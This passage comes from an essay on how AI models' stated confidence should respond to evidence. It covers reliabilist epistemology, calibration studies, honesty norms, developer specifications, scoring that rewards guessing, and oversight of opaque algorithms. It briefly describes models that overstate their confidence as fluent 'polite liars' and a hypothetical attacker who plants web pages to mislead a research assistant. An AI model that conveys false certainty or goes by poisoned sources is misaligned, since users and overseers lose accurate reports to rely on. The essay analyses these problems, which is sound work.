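The last policy is the most accurate, but nobody can follow it, because it requires different confidences in situations where you see the same thing. Beddor counts a process as available only if it gives the same result whenever you learn the same thing, a condition from Hilary Greaves and David Wallace. You then have to choose one number for all the situations that look rainy. The best choice is 0.9, the share of those situations in which it is raining, or P(rain | it looks rainy). Setting your confidence to this conditional probability is the Bayesian rule for updating, which philosophers call conditionalization.

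The result holds in general if you learn only truths, if your prior is the most reliable one, and if your evidence is transparent, so that whenever you learn something, you also learn that you have learned it. Beddor's proof uses a theorem by Greaves and Wallace (2006), who showed that someone who wants to be accurate should, by their own lights, expect to do best by conditionalizing. Averaging over the relevant situations is the same as taking an expectation that gives each of them equal probability, so Beddor can apply the theorem to a prior that reflects those situations instead of the person's own prior.

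If your prior is slightly off, conditionalizing is still close to the best you can do. Someone who thinks the window is right 91% of the time will end up at 0.91 instead of 0.9. But if your prior is bad enough, conditionalizing can make your beliefs less accurate. Suppose Ira's prior makes each green emerald he sees a reason to doubt that the next will be green. Every observation then takes him further from the truth, even though he is following the rule. So it isn't enough to respond to evidence systematically, because the response also has to be in the right direction.

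Philosophers disagree about how best to update beliefs when evidence isn't transparent. Beddor also allows rules of thumb, provided the person can't use a more reliable method.

### Adding a defeater

Suppose your confidence has reached 0.9 and you then learn that a window cleaner is hosing the glass. The pane would look wet in any weather, so if cleaners are as likely to work on rainy days as on dry ones, your confidence should return to 0.5. If cleaners avoid rainy days, it should fall below 0.5. If they don't, but you are only 75% sure that the cleaner is there, it should be about 0.6 (0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.9). If you then learn that the cleaner is actually next door, it should go back up to 0.9.

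Simple forms of reliabilism have trouble with such cases. In an example of Beddor's, Art sees a blue sculpture in a gallery, and the curator tells him that it is a white one under hidden blue lights. The curator has mixed up two sculptures, but Art doesn't know this. He simply ignores what the curator said and goes on believing, correctly, that the sculpture is blue. His eyesight is excellent and the lighting is normal, so if the process behind his belief is vision, it is reliable and the belief counts as justified. Beddor replies that Art presumably thinks curators know their own exhibits, so his prior makes it unlikely that the sculpture is blue given what the curator said. He remains confident anyway, so he hasn't conditionalized. Either he didn't use the most reliable update available, then, or his prior was less than fully reliable.

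That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because almost everyone's prior is less than fully reliable. Beddor makes the better criticism of Art in a note, that he doesn't adjust his confidence at all, even though he could have made at least a rough adjustment.

Beddor's theory also explains when confidence should not change. Roxanne, who checks her fuel gauge against beliefs she got from the gauge, learns only what it reads each day. If she conditionalizes, her confidence in the gauge at the end of the week will equal her initial confidence conditional on those readings. Her conclusions about the tank give her no further evidence about the gauge. By the same reasoning, a model shouldn't become more confident just because it has repeated its answer.

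An internalist can accept all these changes in confidence if the person knows how often it rains and how much to trust the window. But internalists will reject the requirement that the prior actually be reliable, because the victim of a perfect deception can't meet it. Beddor leaves that problem open. It doesn't affect the test, because both sides expect confidence to rise from 0.5 to 0.9 and then fall back to 0.5.

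### True, false and irrelevant passages

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested whether language models follow rules like these. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, both now long superseded, questions on science, trivia and school maths, with different kinds of evidence. By Bayesian standards, supporting evidence should raise confidence, opposing evidence should lower it, and irrelevant evidence should leave it unchanged. These are the results for GPT-3.5-turbo's stated confidence on the science questions:

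| Evidence supplied | Average confidence | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.851 | 67.0% |
| A correct passage | 0.943 | 84.1% |
| A passage with its facts changed to false ones | 0.827 | 57.2% |
| A passage from a different question | 0.714 | 53.0% |
| The correct passage plus false versions of half its sentences | 0.945 | 84.7% |
| The right answer, reached by guesswork or vague memory | 0.835 | 85.4% |

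Correct passages raised confidence, as they should. False passages hardly lowered it, and the only significant drop across all models and measures of confidence was in GPT-4o's stated confidence. On maths questions, false working raised GPT-3.5-turbo's confidence from 0.740 to 0.931, while its share of right answers fell from 7.8% to 2.3%.

Kim and colleagues treat the drop in confidence after an irrelevant passage as a failure, because the passage contains no evidence about the answer. But the passage also distracted the model, and accuracy fell by 0.14 while confidence fell by 0.137. The drop was therefore almost exactly the right size if confidence should track the model's chance of being right. In the last row of the table, the conflict is reversed, because passages based on guesswork raised accuracy by 18 points without raising confidence. That is a mistake if confidence should track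 the success rate, but reasonable if we think guesses are weak evidence. A tester has to decide in advance whether confidence should follow support for the answer or the model's own success rate.

The results for false passages are also hard to interpret. The Bayesian rules concern confidence in one fixed claim, but Kim and colleagues averaged the model's confidence in whatever answer it gave. A false passage may lead the model to switch to the answer the passage supports, with high confidence in that new answer.

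In a second experiment, every passage contained the right answer, but the strength of the evidence varied. The stronger versions came from a reputable source instead of an anonymous post, were more detailed or more recent, or reported a controlled experiment instead of one witness's account. Stronger evidence raised stated confidence each time but didn't always improve accuracy.

### Knowing when the evidence is enough

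In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) measured the size of the changes as well as their direction. They used emergency admissions for four abdominal diseases, medical exam cases, and trivia questions that need facts from three paragraphs. They prepared several versions of each question with different parts of the evidence, and had a model answer each version ten times to measure its success rate. Separately, they asked the model whether it had enough information to answer correctly, and took its confidence from the probabilities of the tokens for "answer" and "seek more".

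They also proved that calibration doesn't guarantee responsiveness. Let c be the confidence and p the success rate for each version, and let c̄_i and p̄_i be their averages over the m_i versions of question i. For two versions s and t, let δ_st = (c_t − c_s) − (p_t − p_s), the gap between the change in confidence and the change in success. Then

E[(c − p)²] = E_i[(c̄_i − p̄_i)²] + E_i[(1 / 2m_i²) × Σ_{s,t} δ_st²],

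where E averages over all versions and E_i over questions, weighted by their number of versions. The first term is the error in a question's average confidence. The second is the error in how confidence changes with the evidence, and a perfectly calibrated model can still have a large one.

One of the exam cases is a two-day-old boy with Hirschsprung disease, a bowel disorder that a biopsy can confirm. These are the results for a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, before and after Li and colleagues trained its confidence to match success rates:

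| Evidence shown | Success rate | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| History and examination | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| History and X-ray | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The average success rate is 0.6. A model that always gave a confidence of 0.6 would be right on average, with a first error term of zero but a second of 0.112. The untrained model's confidence was close to certainty whatever evidence it was given. After training, its confidence rose sharply when the biopsy was added, though it was still far too high with the history alone.

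The trivia questions gave a clearer result. On questions where each fact leads to the next, when the model had the first two paragraphs but not the third, its confidence before training was 0.71, though only 6% of its answers were right. Training lowered this confidence to 0.16. Across all pairs of versions, the correlation between changes in confidence and changes in success rose from 0.27 to 0.72 for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. On the medical questions, the correlation for the trained models was only 0.39 to 0.63, so much of the variation remained unexplained.

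### Changing the words or the answer

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, studied changes that should not affect confidence. They compared five ways of measuring confidence in nine models on four sets of factual questions. To test stated confidence, they kept the answer fixed and asked about it in seven ways, for example on a scale of 0 to 10 or with phrases such as "highly likely". The standard deviation across the seven averaged about 0.1. It was 0.055 for GPT-4o and 0.249 for the smallest model, OLMo-7B. The spread was extreme in some cases, such as one answer for which GPT-4o's stated confidence ranged from 0.05 to 0.95.

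A model that always says "90%" would pass this test perfectly, so Xia and colleagues also checked whether confidence changes when the answer does. They sampled ten answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and compared differences in confidence between groups with differences within groups. Stated confidence scored 0.065, below the 0.091 for random numbers. When asked for the genre of the television comedy *Amen*, one Mistral model was at least 85% confident in answers as different as drama and reggae. The best of the five methods, which scored 0.229, was to ask the model whether its answer was true and use the probability it assigned to "True" as its confidence.

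The method with the best Brier score, a separately trained classifier, scored only 0.072. A simulation by Xia and colleagues helps explain how this can happen. An estimator that was given each question's difficulty and did not use the answer had a calibration error of 0.01 and scored 0.83 at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

Their measure doesn't require knowing which answers are right, so it is easy to apply. It can detect when a confidence score doesn't depend on the answer. But it counts any difference in confidence between answers, even when the wrong answer gets the higher score, so it can't show whether confidence changes in the right direction.

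### Stated confidence as testimony

*Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a philosophical reason to care about responsiveness. It argues that judging stated confidence by calibration is a category error, because "I'm 95% sure" is testimony, not a measurement. We expect a witness, unlike a thermometer, to give reasons as well as accuracy, and to back down when those reasons fail. The paper proposes three norms for a model that describes images: its confidence should respond to defeaters, that confidence should be linked to its stated reasons, and its statements should cohere with its visual input.

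An illustrative probe applied these norms to Claude Sonnet 4.6 using 30 image-classification items. The tests added visual noise, covered parts of the image, challenged the model's answer in words, or pressured it without giving a reason. The model cited specific features of the image to support its answers, but its confidence stayed near the maximum even when mild damage to the image weakened that evidence.

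Thirty items are too few to estimate how much each kind of damage should have lowered confidence, and a dog can still be obvious in a slightly noisy picture. The probe does show why specific reasons shouldn't reassure us by themselves. A witness who says "I saw his face clearly" but stays just as sure after learning that the street was dark isn't relying on that reason.

But the charge of a category error goes too far. Testimony also has a success rate, and Halim's neighbour can sensibly keep a tally of his forecasts. The argument supports only the weaker claim that a good record doesn't give us everything we want from a witness. Even someone who doubts that a model can testify can check whether its stated confidence changes with the reasons it cites.

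### Can a model learn to pass the test?

Training for calibration alone doesn't produce responsiveness and can reduce it. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) edited the traces of a model that answers questions about images, replacing its description of the image with a different one. The model's confidence barely changed in about 40% of comparisons before another team's calibration training, and in between 82% and 90% after it.

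A model trained directly for responsiveness, as in Li and colleagues' work, might learn surface cues, such as the number of documents or a heading that says "biopsy", and pass without weighing the evidence. To guard against this, Li and colleagues added related but useless paragraphs to the trivia versions, so that every version except the one with no paragraphs had three, in shuffled order. They also compared versions with the same amount of useful evidence, and the trained confidence was high only when the decisive paragraph was there. Finally, they compared different patients for whom the model had the same kinds of record. Recognizing the kind of record can't help there, but the correlation between confidence and success on the emergency admissions still rose from 0.14 to 0.45 for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model.

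On the trivia questions, the same correlation rose only from 0.19 to 0.23. The trained model may have learned mainly to detect whether the decisive paragraph was present, perhaps from a cue as simple as a date when the question asks "when". A tester could check this by adding a paragraph with a plausible but irrelevant date.

The best protection is to test with kinds of changes that weren't in the model's training, including defeaters and information that removes them. If the model's confidence changes correctly in all these tests, a reliabilist has little reason to call what the model relies on a surface cue, since it tracks the truth. An internalist may still object that the model needs some reason to treat the cue as evidence, and responsiveness tests can't settle that disagreement. The chatbot with the river database, for example, had a signal that was right at every strength but no information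 about what the signal meant.

### Responsive over which cases?

Responsiveness is also averaged over a class of cases, so the reference-class problem arises again. Biopsies settle only some diagnoses, and a curator's word is weaker evidence in a gallery with many pranksters.

The problem is smaller than it is for calibration, because each comparison keeps the question the same. If two versions of a case differ only in the biopsy, a difference in success can't come from the topic, the language or how rare the disease is. We can often predict the direction of the change without choosing a class, though its size still depends on the class. For example, in almost any plausible set of situations, a wet window is no better evidence of rain once we know that someone is hosing it.

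Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on one medical dataset and tested it on the other. After training on the exam cases, which are harder, the model was too cautious about the emergency admissions, and its Brier score on them worsened from 0.124 to 0.167. But its confidence followed changes in the evidence slightly better than before, with the correlation rising from 0.25 to 0.32. Training on the admissions raised it to 0.39. In an unfamiliar field, a user may therefore learn something from a rise in such a model's confidence after a test result, even if the number it gives is wrong.

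## What honesty norms should require of stated confidence

A tester can remove a biopsy result and see whether a model's confidence drops. An ordinary user asks once and gets one number or phrase. At least three rules could govern what an honest model puts there:

- **Faithful expression:** state the confidence you have.
- **Calibration:** state a confidence that matches how often you are right.
- **Justification:** state only a confidence that your reasons support.

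Aafira follows all three when she says "90%". But it is possible to follow any one of them and break the other two.

Suppose Halim moves to a town where only three days in ten are sunny. He knows this, but because he likes the sun, he feels 90% sure of a sunny day and says so. He is sincere, but his confidence is neither justified nor calibrated.

Next, suppose a chatbot has an internal confidence of 0.9 on half its questions and 0.5 on the other half. It has good reasons for both levels and is right at those rates, but its developer has trained it to say "70%" every time. Its statements are calibrated because it is right 70% of the time overall, but it never states its internal confidence or the confidence its reasons support.

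Finally, an attacker plants convincing web pages for a research assistant to find. The pages support a confidence of 90%. The assistant's internal confidence reacts too little to what it reads and reaches only 60%, but it is instructed to report the confidence its sources support, so it states 90%. Its answers to such questions are right 5% of the time.

| Case | Confidence held | Confidence stated | Reasons support | Share right | Rule followed |
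|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halim in the rainy town | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 30% | Faithful expression |
| Chatbot that always says "70%" | 0.9 or 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 or 0.5 | 70% | Calibration |
| Assistant with planted pages | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 5% | Justification |

The case of the planted pages separates the three rules only for internalists. A reliabilist who counts the attacked cases will say that the pages support a confidence of about 0.05, and therefore that the assistant breaks all three rules.

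Developers face a conflict between faithful expression and calibration whenever they correct a model's numbers from outside, for example by replacing every "90%" with "70%". Users get a better number, but it no longer expresses the model's own confidence. A person who learned that their "90%" claims were right only 70% of the time could become less confident, which would satisfy both rules.

### What philosophers require of an assertion

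Philosophers have mostly studied flat statements, such as "It will rain", and asked what entitles someone to make one. Paul Grice's 1975 account of conversation includes a maxim of quality. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) summarizes it as saying only what you believe to be true and have adequate evidence for. The maxim combines faithful expression with justification, but it doesn't cover how often the speaker is right.

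Timothy Williamson argued in the 1990s for a stricter rule, that you should assert only what you know. One piece of evidence is that "How do you know?" is a fair challenge to almost any assertion. Another is that "It's raining, but I don't know that it is" sounds absurd, even though both halves could be true.

Jennifer Lackey replied in *Norms of Assertion* (2007) that a speaker can properly assert a statement if it is reasonable for her to believe it. In Lackey's best-known example, Stella, a schoolteacher, rejects evolution on religious grounds but recognizes that the scientific evidence supports it. She tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She doesn't believe this, so she doesn't know it, but Lackey thinks she asserts it properly.

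If Lackey is right, a proper assertion need not be sincere. An assistant that reports what its sources support, whatever its internal confidence, is in Stella's position. But both could avoid being insincere by making clear whose view they are giving. Stella believes that the evidence strongly supports evolution, and saying so would give the class the same reason to accept it.

None of these rules transfers directly to a stated confidence. Someone who says there is a 70% chance of rain hasn't asserted that it will rain, so it makes little sense to ask whether they know it will. The justification rule is the closest counterpart to Lackey's rule. Calibration has no counterpart in this debate, because the philosophers were judging statements one at a time.

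### The lottery ticket

A fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and one winner. The draw has taken place, but nobody has announced the result. You hold one ticket and are 0.999 confident that it lost. You can say "99.9%" under all three rules because you have this confidence, your reasons support it exactly, and such claims are true 999 times in 1,000.

Yet most people think you shouldn't say of the ticket, "It lost". A friend could fairly ask how you know, and you would have to admit that you haven't seen the result. Suppose your friend then asks about last night's football match, and you have read in a newspaper that the home team lost. If the paper misprints one result in 200, your confidence should be about 0.995, which is lower than for the ticket, but saying "They lost" seems fine.

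So whether you may state something without qualification can't depend only on how high your justified confidence is. A confidence threshold also leads to contradictions. If 0.999 were enough, you could say of each of the 1,000 tickets that it lost. Together, those statements imply that no ticket won, which you know is false. For any threshold short of certainty, a large enough lottery creates the same problem.

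Williamson's explanation of why it is improper to say "It lost" about a lottery ticket when you haven't seen the result is that you don't know that it lost. Defenders of a justified-belief rule can answer that high confidence may be justified when outright belief isn't. Others think that saying "It lost" is misleading rather than improper, because it suggests that you have seen the result.

The last explanation is the most useful for AI systems because it doesn't require a theory of knowledge. Suppose a shop delivers 99.9% of its parcels within five days, and on the sixth day a customer asks its chatbot, which can't see the tracking data, whether a parcel has arrived. If the chatbot replies "Yes, it has arrived", the customer will assume it checked, and may stop asking the courier. The reply "99.9% of our parcels arrive by now, but I can't see yours" is just as accurate and doesn't suggest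 that the chatbot checked.

The distinction matters less when the stakes are low. When people state things from memory without hedging, they are wrong far more often than once in 1,000 times, and a chatbot that hedged every such statement would be tiresome. But the lottery example does rule out a policy of dropping the hedge whenever confidence passes some threshold.

### What AI developers have asked for

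In *Truthful AI* (2021), Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguished an honest system, which says what it believes, from a truthful one, which avoids saying false things. They preferred to set standards for truthfulness, partly because a system's beliefs are hard to establish. Their proposed standard targets statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognized this. It considers both the success rate and what was available to the system, and the second part is close to a justification rule.

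The January 2026 version of *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, combines all three rules in its clause on calibration. Anthropic wants Claude's uncertainty to be calibrated and based on evidence and sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with official scientific or government bodies, and wants Claude to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. A passage quoted by Mowshowitz in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* gives a reason for wanting more than sincerity: people need to trust what AIs tell them "both about themselves and about the world." Expressing confidence faithfully helps people trust what an AI says about itself, and calibration helps them trust what it says about the world.

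The clause works well for a model like Aafira, whose confidence is already accurate and well supported, but it doesn't settle what a model should do if its internal confidence is too high. If the model reports that confidence, it will be badly calibrated, and if it reports less, it will understate its confidence. It can comply fully only if its internal confidence changes, and correcting lasting errors is mostly a job for the people who train the model.

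OpenAI's first Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, ranked five outcomes in May 2024. From best to worst, they were a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Every sensible scoring rule produces this order, but the order alone doesn't determine when a model should hedge. If the outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, a model that is right 70% of the time averages 2.8 points with confident answers and 2.4 with hedged ones. With these points, confident answers score higher on average whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. For hedging to be worthwhile at 70%, a confident wrong answer has to score much lower than a hedged wrong answer.

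The overview of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) treats expressing uncertainty as a way to limit the damage from mistakes, such as a wrong dose of medicine. That purpose favours requiring calibration rather than only sincerity, since a model's sincerity about a wrong dose does not make the patient safer.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, including honesty and transparency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) defines this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Being truthful about one's uncertainty is faithful expression. A model that was sincerely 95% sure but right 60% of the time would meet that part of the definition, though it would be wrong about what it knows. It would also fall short on the value of care,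 which includes doing work that people can rely on.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and contrasts its rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character. The larger difference for this section is that Anthropic explicitly asks for stated confidence to be calibrated and supported by good reasons. Both companies' documents set out aims, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

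### Training a model to report its own confidence

Whether models follow the faithful expression rule is partly an empirical question. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's stated confidence with the agreement among repeated samples, which it treats as the model's internal confidence. Its faithfulness score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the two always match.

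They then trained small open models to score higher, using reinforcement learning:

1. The model writes several answers to a question and attaches a confidence to each sentence.
2. The researchers estimate the internal confidence for each sentence and calculate F, the share of sentences where it is close to the stated one.
3. The model predicts its own F. Call this prediction F′.
4. The accuracy of the prediction is Z = 1 − (F′ − F)², which is 1 if the model judged its own faithfulness perfectly.
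5. Answers with above-average faithfulness earn extra reward. The training multiplies this extra by 1 + Z, so it counts for most when the model also knew how faithful it was being.

Smaller rewards for correct answers, calibration and the right format discourage the model from becoming faithful at the expense of everything else. The training used 2,000 questions from one trivia dataset, and the tests covered ten datasets, including mathematics and science. These are some of the averages, with Brier scores for the internal confidence.

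| Model and training | Faithfulness | Right answers | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| Llama, ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| Llama, with self-prediction | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| Qwen, imitation of hedged examples | 0.67 | 38% | 0.41 |
| Qwen, ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
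| Qwen, with self-prediction | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |
| GPT-5, with a prompt to encourage faithfulness | 0.61 | 69% | 0.19 |

Models can be trained to express their confidence faithfully, and the improvement carried over from trivia to quite different subjects. The table also shows that faithfulness is only loosely tied to accuracy. GPT-5 and the retrained Qwen model have the same Brier score, but Qwen's stated confidence matches its internal confidence much better. Training Qwen to imitate hedged examples made it more faithful but made both its answers and its internal confidence worse. Adding self-prediction made Llama more faithful than ordinary reinforcement learning did, but left its internal confidence further from the truth. Liu and colleagues describe the trade-off between faithfulness and calibration as inherent, and say that which matters more depends on the application.

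The faithfulness score treats agreement among samples as the model's real confidence, so a model that gives the same wrong date in every sample counts as perfectly faithful when it says "100%". The training also rewards the match that the score measures, so a high score doesn't show that stated confidence would match another internal measure, such as a probe. Ghosh and colleagues found almost no correlation between those two in the models they tested.

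In a second stage, another model turned the numbers into phrases that suited the context, such as "probably". Faithfulness stayed at 0.82 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen. It is encouraging that the conversion reduced faithfulness only slightly, because most users will see phrases like these.

### Why tests reward guessing

Models have had little incentive to express uncertainty. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

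Kalai and colleagues trace such errors to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns from text in which some facts appear too rarely to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model can still avoid these errors by declining to answer. The second stage discourages this, because developers tune and select models to do well on tests, and nine of the ten popular tests the researchers reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know".

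Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 60 if it admits ignorance on those 40, and 68 on average if it guesses.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in a test's instructions. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points. The guesser in the example would then expect to gain 8 points from lucky guesses and lose 96 from wrong ones, for a total of 60 + 8 − 96 = −28, while the model that admits ignorance would still score 60.

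Changing how a test is scored can reverse the ranking of two models. When the paper came out, OpenAI, where several of its authors worked, published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. A smaller version of GPT-5 got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. If only right answers count, o4-mini ranks higher. If each wrong answer also subtracts a point, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer model scores −4.

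Some test makers have since adopted such penalties. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis released AA-Omniscience in November 2025, which takes away as much for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one and leaves the score unchanged when a model declines. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the training reward instead. Their model gets one point for a right answer, minus the Brier penalty for its stated confidence. If the answer has a chance p of being right and the model states q, the expected reward is

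p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)².

This score is highest when the model picks the answer most likely to be right and states the true chance that it is right, so the model gains nothing by overstating its confidence or by choosing an obviously wrong answer and giving it low confidence.

These methods enforce calibration, but they don't check whether the stated confidence is the model's own or whether the model has good reasons for it. A test with a confidence target is also coarse, because it reveals only whether the model's confidence is above or below the target t. Such a test is still a large improvement on tests that make bluffing the best strategy.

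### The polite liar

DeVilling argues that calibration is the wrong thing to ask for. The "polite liar" of the title is a model that states things it has no way of knowing in a courteous, authoritative tone. DeVilling attributes this to training on people's preferences. Raters like fluent, complete answers and mark down admissions of ignorance, so the model learns to sound sure. DeVilling compares the result to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, speech produced without concern for whether it is true. It differs from ordinary lying because it requires no intention to deceive.

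A model that has 70% confidence in each of its answers to 50 trivia questions and gets exactly 35 right is perfectly calibrated on those questions. But if it words every answer as "The answer is X", a user who believes it will be wrong 30% of the time.

The example is a good objection to measuring calibration on a number the user never sees, but a much weaker objection to a calibration rule for stated confidence. If "The answer is X" conveys a confidence close to 1, then the model's stated confidence is too high by about 0.3, and an ordinary calibration test on its words would detect the error. The model also breaks the rule of faithful expression, because it conveys more confidence than it has.

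A regular user might learn to discount the flat tone, but only by the same amount for every answer. Suppose the model answers 50 more questions with an internal confidence of 0.98 and gets 49 right. The user sees 100 equally firm statements, of which 84 are true. By keeping a tally, the user could learn to treat each as 84% likely, but couldn't recover the refinement lost when the model states them all in the same tone.

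DeVilling's explanation of the problem is only partly convincing. The claim that truth has no influence on the training reward goes too far, since raters notice some errors and developers also reward answers that a program has checked. But *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* found that rewarding only correct answers makes overconfidence worse. Training seems to lack a reward for the stated confidence itself, which Damani and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both supply.

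DeVilling proposes a justification rule under which the force of a statement should be proportional to the evidence for it. The measure, Φ, is the ratio of expressed confidence to evidential support, and its ideal value is 1. However, a ratio treats very different mistakes alike. Φ is 2 if a model expresses 0.9 confidence where the evidence supports 0.45, and also if it expresses 0.02 where the evidence supports 0.01. Measuring evidential support is harder still, as DeVilling acknowledges. One suggested stand-in is how close a claim is to the training text, but a popular misconception would then count as well supported.

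DeVilling also suggests wording to match each level of confidence, with direct statements above 90%. The lottery ticket is a counterexample. A model that is 99.9% confident that the ticket lost would say "It lost", although DeVilling's own principle should forbid a model to speak as if it had seen the result.

### Numbers and reasons

If calibration isn't enough, one might also ask models to give their reasons. One objection is that ordinary users can act on a number but not on a list of reasons. A patient who should accept a treatment only if the chance of a broken finger is above 80% can tell from "70%" to decline it. The same patient can't use "The finger is swollen and hurts a little, but there is no bruising" without knowing how often such fingers are broken, which a calibrated number already takes into account.

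The reply is right about most decisions, but it assumes that the number is calibrated for questions like the user's. For the model that was right 90% of the time overall but 50% of the time on rare topics without a source, "90%" would mislead the users who needed a warning. A short reason, such as "I found no source for this", would at least tell them what to check. Reasons also help experts who can judge them, if those reasons are the real basis of the confidence, which a plausible reasoning trace doesn't guarantee.

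A sensible norm would therefore require the model, as a matter of honesty, to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, in its numbers or its tone. A model that sincerely states a wrong number is mistaken rather than dishonest, but the user suffers either way, so the developer should be responsible for making the model's confidence accurate and responsive to evidence. Until the developer can do this, correcting the number outside the model is better than leaving it wrong, as long as the developer discloses the correction.

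The model should also give a reason for its uncertainty when the user can act on that reason. The chatbot helping the customer with the missing parcel can't see the tracking data. Saying so takes one sentence, and the customer then knows to ask the courier.

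## What human oversight should check

Overseers often have nobody who can explain an AI system's result to them. A hospital manager who approves a diagnostic system, or a police officer who acts on a robot's reading, may have to rely on a computation that no person could follow. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process "epistemically opaque" to anyone who doesn't know every element of it that matters for judging the result. He contrasted computations with mathematical proofs, which mathematicians can often go through step by step.

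### Transparency or reliability

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, compares two accounts of when a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output:

- **The transparency view:** someone has shown how the algorithm arrived at the output, and the person has reasons to believe that it happened that way.
- **Computational reliabilism:** a reliable algorithm produced the output, meaning one that tends to produce true outputs most of the time.

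Durán defends the second, which applies Goldman's theory to algorithms. We can't observe a tendency directly, so Durán looks for three types of "reliability indicators". Technical indicators include error rates and checks against independent data. Scientific indicators concern whether the algorithm uses sound concepts and theories from its field, and whether experts helped build it. Social indicators include debate, replication and trials by people who didn't build it.

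Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used a system called BenevolentAI to find existing drugs that might help patients, and it identified the arthritis drug baricitinib. As grounds for trusting this result, a supporter of transparency would cite the system's map of relationships between drugs, genes and diseases, which shows that baricitinib acts on a protein that helps the virus enter cells. Durán would point to the record of the search method, the biomedical knowledge built into the system, and the debate and laboratory tests that followed.

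Durán's second example is a 2016 classifier by Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang that labelled people as criminal or non-criminal from ID photos. It scored 0.954 at ranking photos of convicted or wanted people above the others, where 0.5 is chance. Durán says nobody is justified in believing its labels, however accurate, because the classifier has no connection to any theory or evidence about crime.

This is hard to reconcile with Durán's own definition, under which a tendency to be right would be enough. A better reason to reject the labels is that the test gives little evidence of how often they would be right in use. Suppose the classifier labels 95% of each group correctly. About 730 of the 1,850 people in the photos were convicted or wanted, so 92% of its "criminal" labels would be right. In a crowd of 10,000 with 100 offenders, it would flag 95 offenders and 495 other people, so only 16% of its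 "criminal" labels would be right. The missing theory matters because it leaves us little reason to expect the classifier to work on new photos at all.

Transparency can help a reliabilist in the same way. In a well-known case, a classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves relied on snow in the background. Anyone who finds this out can predict that the classifier will mistake a husky in snow for a wolf, even if no such picture was in the test.

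The word "internal" can cause confusion here. Durán calls transparency internal because it concerns the inside of the algorithm, while internalists use the word for reasons available to the believer. A test record lies outside the algorithm, but it gives a manager who has read it a reason in the internalist sense. A correct diagram of the algorithm gives the manager no such reason if they can't understand it.

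### Rare but serious errors

Humphreys objected that a success rate ignores how bad the failures are. He thought that if a face-recognition system with an excellent record names the wrong suspect, we should stop calling it reliable, even though one mistake hardly changes the rate. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) applies this to the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself after about 37 seconds of flight in 1996. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4, where it had always worked. On Ariane 5, a number for horizontal velocity became too large for the format the software used to store it.

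Durán answers Humphreys with four conditions for continuing to call an algorithm reliable:

1. Run it again under similar conditions. If the same serious error comes back, it is probably systematic, and if not, it may have been bad luck.
2. Treat reliability as conditional. If people start wearing masks, suspend judgement about a face-recognition system tested on bare faces until the old conditions return or someone adapts it.
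3. Keep relying on an indicator only until a better one undermines it, as knowledge about the causes of crime undermines the use of facial traits.
4. Let the relevant community examine critical outputs and overrule the other indicators. A system called NarxCare flagged a patient for drug misuse because her pets' prescriptions were in her name, which a check of her records would have revealed.

The second condition is the most useful, because an overseer can use it to judge when to stop relying on a system before anything has gone wrong. The first is weak because a system that makes a grave error at random once in 1,000 runs will almost always pass a repeat run, but will still make about 100 such errors in 100,000 cases.

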